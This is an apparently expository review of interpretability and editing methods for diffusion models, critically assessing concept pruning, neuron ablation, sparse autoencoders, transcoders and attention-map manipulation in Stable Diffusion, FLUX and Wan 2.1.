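ConceptPrune deletes less than 3% of the weights in the matrices it prunes, or about 0.12% of the whole model. The total is small mostly because the experimenter sets the percentage in step 4 (1% for nudity, 2% for styles and objects, 5% for gender), and no single denoising step can mark more than that. Chavhan and colleagues take the small total to mean that a very small part of the network generates a concept. The more informative result is that deleting so few weights was enough to remove the concept.

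The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million weights, so 0.12% of them is about a million, spread over 16 layers. This does not narrow Van Gogh's style down to a handful of neurons.

One result suggests that the chosen weights are specific to the concept. Chavhan and colleagues also deleted weights from the same high-scoring group that scored higher on the reference prompts than on the target prompts. The objects then disappeared while Van Gogh's style remained. Deleting important weights at random could hardly produce such opposite effects, but Chavhan and colleagues show this only in example images.

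Pooling over 10 early steps gives only limited support to Chavhan and colleagues' suggestion that marks from these steps suffice because styles and objects form early in denoising. The early steps are used only to choose the weights, which are then removed at all 50 steps. A neuron that is active for Van Gogh at step 5 may well be active at step 40 too. A proper test of timing would choose weights from the last 10 steps, or delete the chosen weights only during certain steps.

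### Deleting weights to add a subject

In Cones, switching off "concept neurons" makes the subject appear. Liu and colleagues start with a few photographs of a particular subject, such as someone's cat, that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't yet draw. They define a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is low when the model reproduces this cat from a prompt with a special identifier and still draws other cats normally. Shrinking a parameter $\theta$ slightly, to $\alpha\theta$, changes the loss to about

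$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

The loss therefore falls when $\theta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta$ is positive. If the signs were random, half of all parameters would meet this condition, so the method adds up the product at several values of $\theta$ and selects only parameters whose total exceeds a threshold. It then sets these parameters to zero, without further training.

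Liu and colleagues report that this works about as well as optimising the same parameters at full precision. They also found that the deletions can be combined. When they deleted the parameters for a cat together with those for a wooden pot, the model could draw both in one picture.

They conclude that the model has concept neurons for its subjects, by analogy with cells in the human brain. The analogy doesn't fit well because the original model had no knowledge of this particular cat, so none of its parameters could have represented it beforehand. The method is closer to fine-tuning in which each parameter can only be left unchanged or set to zero. It shows, surprisingly, that deletions alone can teach a model a new subject, but it doesn't show that the deleted parameters represented that subject.

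ConceptPrune and Cones use similar terms for neurons whose deletion has nearly opposite effects. Deleting the neurons that ConceptPrune identifies removes a concept that the model could already generate, while deleting those that Cones identifies adds a new one.

### Switching off neurons in cross-attention

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, tested whether switching off neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5 could by itself erase a concept. For each neuron in the query, key and value matrices of cross-attention, they measured how strongly a small change to the neuron affects the CLIP score between the prompt and the image. They selected the neurons whose effect was more than two standard deviations above the average.

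This gave 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" and 14 for "Dog". Switching off the Van Gogh neurons removed his style but also harmed images of unrelated things, such as a realistic man. The model could still draw dogs after the 14 dog neurons were switched off. Mansi and colleagues suggest that the Van Gogh neurons also hold information about other concepts, and that information about dogs is spread across the whole network.

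Both explanations are reasonable, but the only evidence is a few example images, with no comparison to switching off 14 or 23 random neurons. It is also unclear what was switched off. The paper defines a concept neuron as a single parameter, yet each matrix has between about 100,000 and 1.6 million entries, and a cut-off at two standard deviations would normally select thousands of them. Counts of 14 and 23 would make more sense for larger units, which may be whole attention heads, since the paper also plots average gradients for each head. Switching off 23 heads could easily damage an image of a realistic man, while switching off 23 single weights should hardly affect it.

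The results are consistent with ConceptPrune's success with objects. Mansi and colleagues switched off 14 units in cross-attention, while ConceptPrune deletes up to a million weights in a different sublayer, so it might remove a concept that survived their smaller change.

Mansi and colleagues cite the failure with dogs as a reason to fine-tune the model. Their method, TRuST, selects the neurons again after every update, because the neurons that matter for a concept change as training suppresses that concept. This is some evidence against a fixed set of dog neurons. TRuST erases concepts much more reliably than switching neurons off, but it can also harm related concepts. Without a penalty for harming other concepts, unlearning "dog" also made the model worse at generating cats, though not mountains. Even with the penalty, unlearning Van Gogh lowered the score for the other things in the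 same prompts from 0.933 to 0.817, particularly for flowers and trees, which he often painted.

NeurErase targets both specific neurons and specific steps. According to Li and colleagues, it identifies neurons in the value projections of cross-attention and deactivates them only during early denoising steps. Comparing this with deactivating the same neurons only in late steps would test whether the timing matters, a test that ConceptPrune lacks.

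Other recent methods differ in what they change once they have located a concept. Forget-It-All scores and prunes weights in the second feed-forward matrix, as ConceptPrune does. *ActErase* (2026) also works on the feed-forward networks, but it replaces activations during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. Li and colleagues fine-tune the modules that respond most to a concept, which they find by comparing a prompt that describes the concept with an empty prompt. This comparison is rather loose, because a module that responds to "a photo of a parachute" but not to an empty prompt may be responding to the parachute, the word "photo" or the presence of any text. ConceptPrune's prompt pairs differ only in the style or object, so they are better suited to locating a specific concept.

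### A few channels with very large values

In many transformers, a few channels of the residual stream have values far larger than the rest. Turri and colleagues studied these "massive activations" in Qwen-Image, SANA 1.5 and three versions of FLUX. For each image and each layer, they ranked the channels by the absolute value of their average over all positions. They then zeroed the top few channels at every layer and step, and in a separate run zeroed the same number from the bottom of the ranking.

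Removing the top channels sharply reduced image quality and the match with the prompt in all five models, while removing the bottom channels had little effect. In models with separate streams for text and image, removing top channels from either stream reduced the match with the prompt by about the same amount, but removing them from the image stream caused much heavier artefacts. Without the top channels of the text stream, the model could still generate a plausible image, though often of the wrong thing.

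Some earlier studies treated these channels as outliers that make a model's features less useful, and others found that they affect fine detail but hardly change the overall content. Turri and colleagues argue that these channels are the main carriers of meaning.

The effect of zeroing a massive channel is weak evidence that the channel holds information. A normalisation step comes before most sublayers, and a massive channel can dominate it. Suppose a vector has 3,072 channels, the width of FLUX.1, and that 3,071 of them have a size of about 1 while one has a size of 100. The root-mean-square size of the vector is then about 2.1. Without the large channel it is about 1, so every other channel is about twice as large after normalisation. Zeroing the large channel would therefore change the next sublayer's entire input, even if that channel held no information.

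The bottom channels are also a weak control, because zeroing a channel that is already close to zero changes very little. A fairer control would disturb random channels by an equal amount. A lower CLIP score also does not prove that the model has lost the meaning of the prompt, since an image full of artefacts is harder to match to any description.

Two further experiments are more convincing. In one version of FLUX, Turri and colleagues sorted the image positions into two groups by their values in the 12 top channels. At the best layer, one group overlapped with the main subject of the picture by about 50% of their combined area. The 12 bottom channels gave about 20%, and 12 random ones were in between. So the massive channels contain information about where the subject is.

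In the other experiment, they generated two images from the same noise with different prompts, and copied the top channels from one run into the other within the subject's region. The image moved towards the prompt that supplied the channels while keeping much of its own content. The copied values have a normal size for those channels, so a missing outlier can't alone explain the change. Copying the channels is therefore partly sufficient to change the subject. But the same channels would be important for a horse, a teapot or a church, so they don't represent any one of these subjects.

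### Does a neuron represent a concept?

If switching off a neuron makes a concept disappear, this does not prove that the neuron represents the concept, for three main reasons. The neuron may also contribute to other concepts, other neurons may have the same function, or removing the neuron may cause general damage that happens to affect the chosen concept.

Neurons that respond to several concepts are common in other networks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes work by Dreyer and colleagues on the image classifier ResNet50, in which one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. *DUNE* (2026) shows that one neuron in a small language model from Google's Gemma family responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models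 Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), says that individual neurons don't typically correspond to clean concepts.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can miss its other meanings. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how easy it is to tell apart the texts that activate different neurons in a language model. On the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as features from a separately trained sparse model, but they did clearly worse across the full range because their weaker activations formed several distinct groups.

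The weaker activations can add up in Wan because each neuron acts at so many positions. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 at each of 100 positions on a horse and 0.5 at each of 20,000 positions in the grass. It then adds its vector with a total weight of 500 to the horse and 10,000 to the grass. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would call it a horse neuron, but tripling its activations might mostly change the grass.

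Other parts of the network could still produce the dogs that survived in Mansi and colleagues' test. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined this problem more thoroughly in three small language models. He targeted hidden neurons in the ordinary sense. The models answered questions in two stages, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer "Scar". For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate one, in this case "Simba". This usually changed the model's preferred answer to the intermediate one, while copying 12 random neurons never did.

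He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the Lion King question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. So even a well-controlled experiment can identify a sufficient group of neurons when other groups would also be sufficient.

Neurons can also interact. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model translating from English to French and selected the 16 units (entries of attention-head outputs) that a gradient estimate predicted would help most. Some of them made the right answer less likely. The best strength for one unit also depended on the strength of another, so a slider that scales all chosen neurons equally can miss a combination that works.

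General damage is the hardest of the three to rule out, because an intervention that causes it can still pass the usual tests. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a model for the capitals of countries and zeroed 12 selected neurons. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result held for reworded questions. This made it look as though the 12 neurons stored knowledge of capitals.

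But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically around 2.5 with differences of about 0.1. The model needed this constant signal, since zeroing it made every answer less certain, but he found no sign that it contained anything about Paris or Stockholm.

A similar check for Van Gogh would replace the activations of the chosen neurons with those from a run on "a cat" with the same seed. If the style remains after this replacement but disappears when the neurons are zeroed, they were probably supplying something every image needs. Repeating the replacement with Monet would show whether the neurons are specific to Van Gogh or respond to painting in general.

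## Learned features as an alternative to neurons

A neuron that responds to both horses and grass is a poor target for changing only the horse. An alternative is to train a separate sparse model on the network's recorded activations. This model learns features, which are directions in activation space that ideally each represent one concept. The approach depends on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions but uses only a few of those concepts for any one input. If so, each concept can't have its own dimension, but a larger set of overlapping directions might be enough to represent them all.

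### Writing an activation as a few features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used a version that turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $z$ and then rebuilds the vector from it:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

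In the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, $x$ has 1,280 entries and $z$ has 5,120. TopK keeps the 10 or 20 largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $f_i$, is the direction of feature $i$. The autoencoder therefore approximates every activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of at most 20 directions, chosen from 5,120.

Training minimises the squared error plus a small extra term:

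$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the error, and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of that error from features that have long been inactive. Without this term, many features stop activating. Other sparse models replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the entries of $z$. Neither kind of loss has a term for concepts or for how later layers use the activation.

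### Scaling one feature

Multiplying $z_i$ by $\alpha$ changes the reconstruction by $(\alpha-1)\,z_i f_i$, the same expression as for a hidden neuron, with $f_i$ in place of a column of $W_2$. But the reconstruction isn't the activation. Suppose $x = (2, 1.1, 0.3)$, and the autoencoder rebuilds it as 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0). Tripling the second feature gives (2, 3, 0), which has lost the error $e = (0, 0.1, 0.3)$ as well as gaining the edit. Adding the error back gives (2, 3.1, 0.3), or in general

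$$x' = x + (\alpha-1)\,z_i f_i$$

In the U-Net's middle block, the autoencoders explain only 50% to 63% of the variance of the activations, so replacing activations with their reconstructions would discard the remaining 37% to 50% even if $\alpha$ were 1.

For this reason, Tinaz and colleagues add feature directions to the original activation. To place an object in one quarter of the picture, they add $\beta f_i$ at the positions in that quarter and subtract $f_i$ everywhere else. This differs from setting the feature to $\beta$ inside the region and to 0 outside it, although they present the two as equivalent. Setting a feature to 0 subtracts $z_i f_i$, which changes nothing where $z_i$ is already 0. Their method is steering with a learned direction instead of a difference between averages.

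### Layout and style in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Tinaz and colleagues recorded what three blocks near the bottleneck of the U-Net add to the residual stream at the first, middle and last of 50 steps, for 200,000 prompts. They trained separate autoencoders for each step. To name the features, they generated images from another 40,000 prompts and had vision models outline the objects. A feature received an object's name if the overlap between the feature's active area and the object's outlined area was more than half of their combined area.

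They then took 5,000 new prompts and tried to predict where each noun would appear in the finished image, using only the features active at one step. For features from the middle block at the first step, the average overlap between the predicted and real outlines was about 26%. These features come from inside the first pass through the network, before the sampler has changed the latent. At this point, the network's estimate of the finished image shows nothing recognisable.

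With a deterministic sampler, the seed and prompt already fix the layout, so the new finding is that some of it can be read from the activations. It is harder to judge how much, because a crude guess can also score well. In Tang and colleagues' tests of attention maps, which used other images, a mask over the whole picture scored about 20%. The average position of each noun's object across many images would be a better baseline. It would also help to interpret why the pass with the empty prompt gives a coarse layout too, though a less accurate one. That pass receives only noise at the first step, so either the noise itself makes objects more likely in certain places or the predictions partly reflect where objects usually are.

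The interventions covered three stages of generation. One set was meant to move ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a phone, into each quarter of the picture. The other added a direction for a cartoon look, a painting or a beach at every position, over 1,000 prompts. These style edits counted as successful if they increased the image's CLIP similarity to the words for that concept by any amount.

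| Stage | Share of the steps | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Change to the image (LPIPS) in style edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | First 40% | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Random placement would put the object in the right quarter 25% of the time. LPIPS measures how different two images look, and higher means more different. The paper's table gives style success rates of 69% for early edits and 78% for final ones, but its prose swaps them. An edit with random effects might raise the CLIP score about half the time, so these rates are weaker than they look. The average increase in CLIP score was 0.021 in the middle stage and under 0.01 in the other two. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the style, while final ones changed little besides texture.

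Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the model settles composition early and style in the middle. The layout figures fit other evidence about early steps, but the comparison between stages isn't fair, because they used a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final one, and the final stage has half as many steps as the others. The edits at 400 already distorted the pictures, so a stronger middle edit might only have done more damage. Still, nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the drop from 80% to 35% comes from timing.

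The style result also seems to contradict prompt switching, where Sammani and colleagues found that style needs some of the earliest switches. But a prompt switched early stays on through the middle steps, while the early feature edit stops before them, so style may need an intervention that starts early and continues. Alternatively, the direction labelled "cartoon" at the first step may not be a style direction.

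### Linking features with transcoders

An autoencoder describes activations at one place. It gives no direct account of how a feature in one layer produces a feature in a later one, because the signal passes through nonlinear feed-forward networks on the way. A transcoder is designed to solve this problem. It receives the input of a feed-forward network and learns to predict that network's output:

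$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{FFN}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This is also a feed-forward network, but it is much wider and few of its units are active at a time. Like a hidden neuron, each feature responds to one direction in the input and adds another to the output.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained 32 transcoders on FLUX.1-schnell, which generates an image in four steps. Each of the first 16 layers has one transcoder for the text stream and one for the image stream, each with 49,152 features. The loss is the squared error divided by the variance of the real output, plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ that keeps most features at zero. Compared with sparse autoencoders of the same design trained at three layers, the transcoders reached a similar or slightly better balance between accuracy and sparsity.

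To link features, they freeze everything that remains nonlinear at its value for one prompt and one step, namely the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation. The input to a chosen feature, before its ReLU, is then an exact sum of contributions. An earlier feature $i$ contributes

$$A_i = z_i\,(g \odot \text{gate})^{\top} f_i$$

where $g$ is the gradient that shows how the target responds to a change in the residual stream after feature $i$'s block, and the gate is the factor by which FLUX multiplies the feed-forward output. Repeating this for the most influential sources produces a graph of features, at a cost of about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics card.

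The graph also includes transcoder error as a separate source. Features account for 84% of the sum for targets in the text stream but only 46% for targets in the image stream, where error terms account for 30%. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can show what passes through attention but not why the model attends where it does.

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four steps. Text sources accounted for 89.9% of the total attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. To test this pattern, they strongly suppressed the text features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three seeds each. Suppression during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of the 36 images, and suppression during the last two steps removed it from none.

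### From a red feature to a white stop sign

FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even if the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues started from an image-stream feature in layer 10 that is active on red areas of any object. Its graph for this prompt showed that text features for things associated with red, active on the words "stop sign", increased its input more than features for "white" reduced it. If this explains the error, suppressing the red feature alone should often fail, because the words "stop sign" still push the image towards red. Suppressing the associated text features as well should work better.

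They tried both on prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds per prompt. Suppressing only the red feature produced the requested colour in a minority of images. Adding three text features from the graph produced the requested colour in 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each prompt.

Changing four features may work better than changing one for reasons unrelated to the graph. A second experiment therefore always combined the red feature with three others and varied how those three were chosen. It used eight prompts, five of them new, with 30 seeds each. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each edited image compared it with the unedited one.

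| How the three other features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| From the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

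The graph clearly beats the red feature alone. It leads the features that are often active together with the red one by only 5.4 points in the requested colour, which is not statistically significant. It also destroys fewer objects than they do, by 7.9 points, but that gap shrinks to 2.5 points when a vision-language model labels the same images, which is not significant either.

The graph's features destroyed 33 of 240 objects, and nearly all of these must have come from one prompt, a blue strawberry, where they destroyed the object in all 30 images. On the other seven prompts they destroyed about three objects in 210. The model may rely partly on red colour to identify a strawberry, in which case the same text features would contribute to both the colour and the object.

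The graph's advantage was larger in two other models, for which Mazur and colleagues trained new transcoders and had the vision-language model judge the results. On FLUX.1-dev, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of the images that were red without intervention, compared with 62.7% for the features active together with the red feature. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%, but the graph's features also destroyed a third of the objects.

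These are good results for a method of choosing features, but two details weaken them as evidence for the explanation. First, the three features from the graph were its associative sources, so choosing them required interpreting the graph, whereas the competing rules were automatic. Second, "suppression" here means multiplying each activation by −80, which adds $-81\,z_i f_i$ to the sublayer's output and gives the feature a negative value that its ReLU cannot output. The images show that a strong push away from these directions removes the red. Multiplying the activations by 0 would test whether the features are necessary for the red sign.

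### Does a feature stay the same as noise falls?

In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin et al. (2024) report that changing one feature at one diffusion step is enough to change the output meaningfully. They worked in h-space, the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck. A single-step edit requires the feature to have a meaning only at that step, because the sampler carries the effect forward through the latent. An edit over several steps also requires the feature's direction to have the same effect at different noise levels.

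When each step has its own autoencoder, nothing directly links a feature at one step to a feature at another. Tinaz and colleagues matched features across steps by how similar their labels were. Their cartoon feature was number 1,722 of 5,120 in all three autoencoders, which would be very unlikely if the three had started training from unrelated weights. Shared starting weights could explain this. In that case, some features may also keep roughly the same direction across steps, which would be easy to check for the cartoon feature by comparing its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ in the three autoencoders.

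Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, instead trained one autoencoder per layer of PixArt-alpha and used it at every step. Before encoding an activation, their model adjusts it by a scale and a shift that depend on the timestep $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot (1+s_t) + b_t$$

On new data, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions was 0.944 with this adjustment and 0.935 without it. With training on a random sixteenth of the positions, it was 0.964 and 0.962. One set of directions can therefore reconstruct activations at all noise levels nearly as well without timestep information. But a direction's meaning could still change with the noise level. For example, it could help reconstruct a broad outline at high noise and the edge of a roof at low noise. The loss also penalises differences between neighbouring steps, so any stability in the features may come partly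 from this penalty.

Mazur and colleagues use the same kind of adjustment in their transcoders. If $w_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ reads, multiplying the input by $1+s_t$ has the same effect as replacing $w_i$ with $w_i \odot (1+s_t)$. "The same feature" can therefore read a different direction at each step, although it always writes the same one. The adjustment made little difference in the image stream, but in the text stream at layer 12, transcoders without it needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for a similar error.

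A feature can lose its effect even when its direction stays the same. The cat features wrote the same directions at all four steps, but suppressing them late in generation never removed the cat. This comparison is limited because scaling a feature that is nearly inactive late in generation changes it very little. A better test would add the same amount of $f_i$ at each noise level. It would also label the feature separately at each level, using only its activations at that level, and check whether the labels agree.

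### Features compared with neurons

The small Wan model has far more hidden neurons per block than residual channels, so the columns of $W_2$ almost certainly span the output space. Every edit $(\alpha-1)\,z_i f_i$ to the feed-forward output then equals $W_2\,\Delta h$ for some change $\Delta h$ to the hidden layer. Scaling one feature is therefore equivalent to changing many neurons in a coordinated way, which a slider over a band of neurons can't do.

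Many features look very selective. *Revelio (2024)* shows autoencoder features from a diffusion model that respond to particular dog breeds, such as the Samoyed. Mazur and colleagues found features for cat eyes, hands gripping objects and reflections in water. But they inspected only about 2,000 of their 1.6 million features, ranked by a score that favours sharp peaks, and they mostly show each feature's strongest activations. Neurons can look just as selective when chosen and shown this way. In language models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a clear advantage for features over neurons only across the full range of activations.

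A feature with a clear label may also be a poor target for intervention. Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that respond to "without" in "a room without a cat". Amplifying them left the cat out of 12.5% of images, compared with 8.75% with no intervention.

Side effects depend on the feature. Two features in neighbouring layers both respond to reflections. Suppressing the layer-11 feature left the reflecting surface intact in 38 of the 44 images where the reflection faded, compared with 18 of 48 for the layer-12 feature. Suppressing two other layer-11 features, which had little influence in the graph, left all 85 images unchanged. These interventions run the transcoder in place of the real feed-forward network, so this result is also a control for the method. It shows that the substitution alone didn't visibly change the images, at least at layer 11.

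Neurons are better on cost and faithfulness, since they need no training and their contributions add up exactly to the sublayer's output.

| Units | Active at one position | Accuracy of the reconstruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | Any number | Exact | None |
| Autoencoders, Tinaz and colleagues, middle block | 10 or 20 of 5,120 | 50–63% of variance | About 20 minutes on one A6000 |
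| Autoencoders, Huang and colleagues | 5% of the dictionary | Cosine similarity of 0.94–0.96 | 40 hours on eight A100s |
| Transcoders, Mazur and colleagues, image stream | 82–605 of 49,152 | 70–96% of variance | About 10 hours on one H100 for six |

Huang and colleagues give up some sparsity to achieve high accuracy. Their dictionary has 16 features for every entry of the activation vector, so if 5% of the features are active, the code has 0.8 active features per entry and is hardly a short description of the vector. Small errors can also accumulate. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 feed-forward networks at once, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The pictures kept their composition but differed in fine detail.

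None of these comparisons shows that features control images better than neurons do. Tinaz and colleagues compare their object placements with chance, and Mazur and colleagues compare features with other features from the same dictionary. A direct test would choose four features and four neurons by the same rule, scale them until they disturb the residual stream equally, and count how often each produces the requested colour and how often it destroys the object.

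### Are features artefacts of the dictionary?

The experimenter chooses how many features a dictionary has and how many can be active, and training favours short, accurate descriptions of activations. A direction can meet both criteria even if the network itself doesn't use it as a unit. Suppose a model represents "tomato" and "red" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, which later layers read separately, and the two nearly always occur together. Describing a red tomato with two features gives a penalty $\lVert z\rVert_1$ of $1+1=2$, while a single feature halfway between them gives only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The dictionary will therefore tend to merge them, and scaling the merged feature will change both the colour and the object.

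Tinaz and colleagues found another apparent artefact. Some features were active only in certain corners or along the edges of the image, regardless of its content. They suggest that TopK causes this, because when a position has fewer than $k$ meaningful concepts, the autoencoder can still fill the remaining places with directions that happen to reduce the error. They also often found several features active on the same region, such as the food in a bowl. These could represent different properties of the food, or the dictionary could have split one concept into several features.

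One reply is that interventions on features have specific effects on images not used to train the dictionary. An arbitrary direction shouldn't move a dog to the top left of a picture in most attempts. This is a good argument that features aren't meaningless, but it doesn't show that the network uses them as units, because later layers can respond to a merged "red tomato" direction as they do to other steering vectors.

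The graphs are stronger evidence because they predict how features affect one another. Mazur and colleagues removed single features from the original FLUX, with its real feed-forward networks in place, and measured the change in other features. For image targets, the median rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.69. The links therefore reflect something about the original network, even though both ends of each link are still directions from the dictionary. The colour results were also similar in three models, each with its own dictionary, so they are less likely to be an accident of one training run.

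Neurons also form a dictionary, whose directions are the columns of $W_2$, but GELU gives single neurons a special status that doesn't depend on an experimenter's choice of loss.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. A researcher who wants a white stop sign needs only a direction that works, and can compare the learned feature with the difference between average activations for red and white objects. If the two work equally well, training the dictionary took more computation without giving a better result. To claim that the model has a unit for redness, the researcher would need the feature to reappear, with the same effect on the image, when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed and twice as many features.

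## One video model probed by token, step, layer and neuron

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of target in an image model. Two tools for artists cover prompt tokens, diffusion steps, blocks and hidden neurons in video models built on the small Wan 2.1. AttentionBender, by Cole and Grierson, alters cross-attention maps and renders short clips offline. Real-Time AttentionBender, by Cole and colleagues, also targets self-attention and the feed-forward network, and lets users change settings while the video plays.

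### Bending the attention maps

AttentionBender treats each token's attention map as a small video. For a clip of 25 frames at 640 by 368 pixels, the denoiser works on 7 × 23 × 40 positions, so the map for "horse" becomes seven frames of 23 by 40 weights. The tool applies the same two-dimensional operation, such as a shift to the right, to every frame. It can then rescale the weights at each position so that they sum to 1 again. Finally, it flattens the map and multiplies it by the values as usual.

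Cole and Grierson used five prompts: a rose in a vase, a galloping horse, a pirate ship in a storm, an actor walking towards the camera and a Hollywood kiss. They ran each with three seeds and ten diffusion steps. The configuration in their appendix lists 303 settings. Adding one unedited clip makes 304 videos for each of the 15 pairs of prompt and seed, which matches the total of 4,560 they report.

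| Operation | Strengths | Targets varied | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 8, from 0.25 to 3 | Token, steps, blocks | 192 |
| Sharpen | 5, from 0.5 to 2 | Steps, blocks | 60 |
| Shift, horizontal or vertical | 12 each, up to half the frame | None | 24 |
| Rotate | 5, from −90° to 90° | Token | 10 |
| Amplify | 5, from 0.5 to 1.5 | Token | 10 |
| Blur | 5, from 0.5 to 2 | None | 5 |
| Flip | Horizontal, vertical | None | 2 |

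The findings about steps and blocks therefore come only from scaling and sharpening. Cole and Grierson judged the clips by eye, comparing them in a large grid with the unedited versions at the top, and used no metric or outside raters. They present the results as observations about one model, meant to build an artist's intuition, and don't claim general laws.

Shifting the maps of all tokens moved the main subject in the expected direction across prompts and seeds, but the subject often smeared or fell apart. One rose moved to the right intact. Scaling the maps by 1.04 made the ship slightly larger, while larger factors deformed it. The next factor in the configuration is 1.43, so the deformation could begin anywhere between the two. Rotation also damaged most scenes, although the roughly symmetrical rose sometimes survived. Blurring the maps smoothed fur and faces but left the composition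 mostly intact, and sharpening them added texture to both subject and background.

### Why subjects move but break up

A little algebra explains much of this. Let $A$ be one head's attention map, with a row for each latent position and a column for each token, and let $V$ hold the tokens' values. Moving every token's map in the same way means multiplying $A$ from the left by a matrix $S$, whose rows specify which old positions supply the weights at each new one. The head's output becomes

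$$A'V = (SA)V = S(AV)$$

Moving all the maps is therefore the same as leaving them alone and moving the output. This holds for every head, and the matrix that merges the heads acts at each position separately, so it holds for the whole sublayer. With $c_p$ for what cross-attention would have added at position $p$, a shift of $d$ columns changes the update to

$$x_p \leftarrow x_p + c_{p-d}$$

The edges are an exception, because there are no values beyond them to move in. AttentionBender repeats the border values there by default, and anything that moves past the opposite edge is lost.

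The edit thus moves only 30 of the 90 contributions to the residual stream. Self-attention and the feed-forward networks still add their outputs at the usual positions, though they compute them from the edited input. A position may receive the prompt's contribution for a horse while the rest of the block processes it as grass. Wen, Wu and colleagues describe self-attention in this Wan model as strongest between nearby pixels and weaker between distant frames, so a displaced horse contribution will mix mainly with the content already around its new position.

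The shift can also compound. Suppose block 1 would normally write "horse" at column 10, and a shift of four columns, or 64 pixels, puts it at column 14. If block 2 then locates the horse at column 14, the edit makes it write at column 18. Repeated over thirty blocks at each of ten steps, this could smear the horse in the direction of the shift, much as in the clips. One could test this by recording the maps from an unedited run, shifting them once, and inserting those fixed copies into the new run, so that the edit no longer affects its own maps. If the horse held together much better, compounding was the main problem.

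Flips, rotations and scaling are also limited because each position covers 16 by 16 pixels. The tool in effect rearranges 920 tiles per latent frame without turning or resizing what is on them. A vertical flip can put the contribution for a hoof where the nose was, but the hoof stays upright. In the flipped horse clip, the nose became hoof-like, while an eye and mane remained recognisable.

Cole and Grierson take the failed vertical flip as a sign that cross-attention roughly distributes content, while the values and feed-forward networks enforce its familiar appearance. That may be right, but the flip is weak evidence because the tiles would still be upright even if the tool flipped the output of every sublayer. The horizontal and vertical shifts are better tests because moving a tile doesn't require changing its content.

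The same algebra applies to blur, where $S$ averages neighbouring positions. The tool smooths what cross-attention adds and leaves the other 60 contributions as sharp as their inputs allow, so one would expect it to remove texture but change the layout little. In the kiss clips, facial detail and individual identity disappeared first, while the pose remained.

### The amplification puzzle

Amplifying every token's weight by the same factor $\alpha$ should do nothing if the tool then renormalises:

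$$\frac{\alpha A_{pj}}{\sum_k \alpha A_{pk}} = A_{pj}$$

Cole and Grierson write that they transformed the maps after the softmax and renormalised them before multiplying by the values. Yet they report that factors below 1 often reduced surface detail, factors above 1 tended to increase texture and contrast, and a factor of 2 sometimes made subjects move faster or more erratically.

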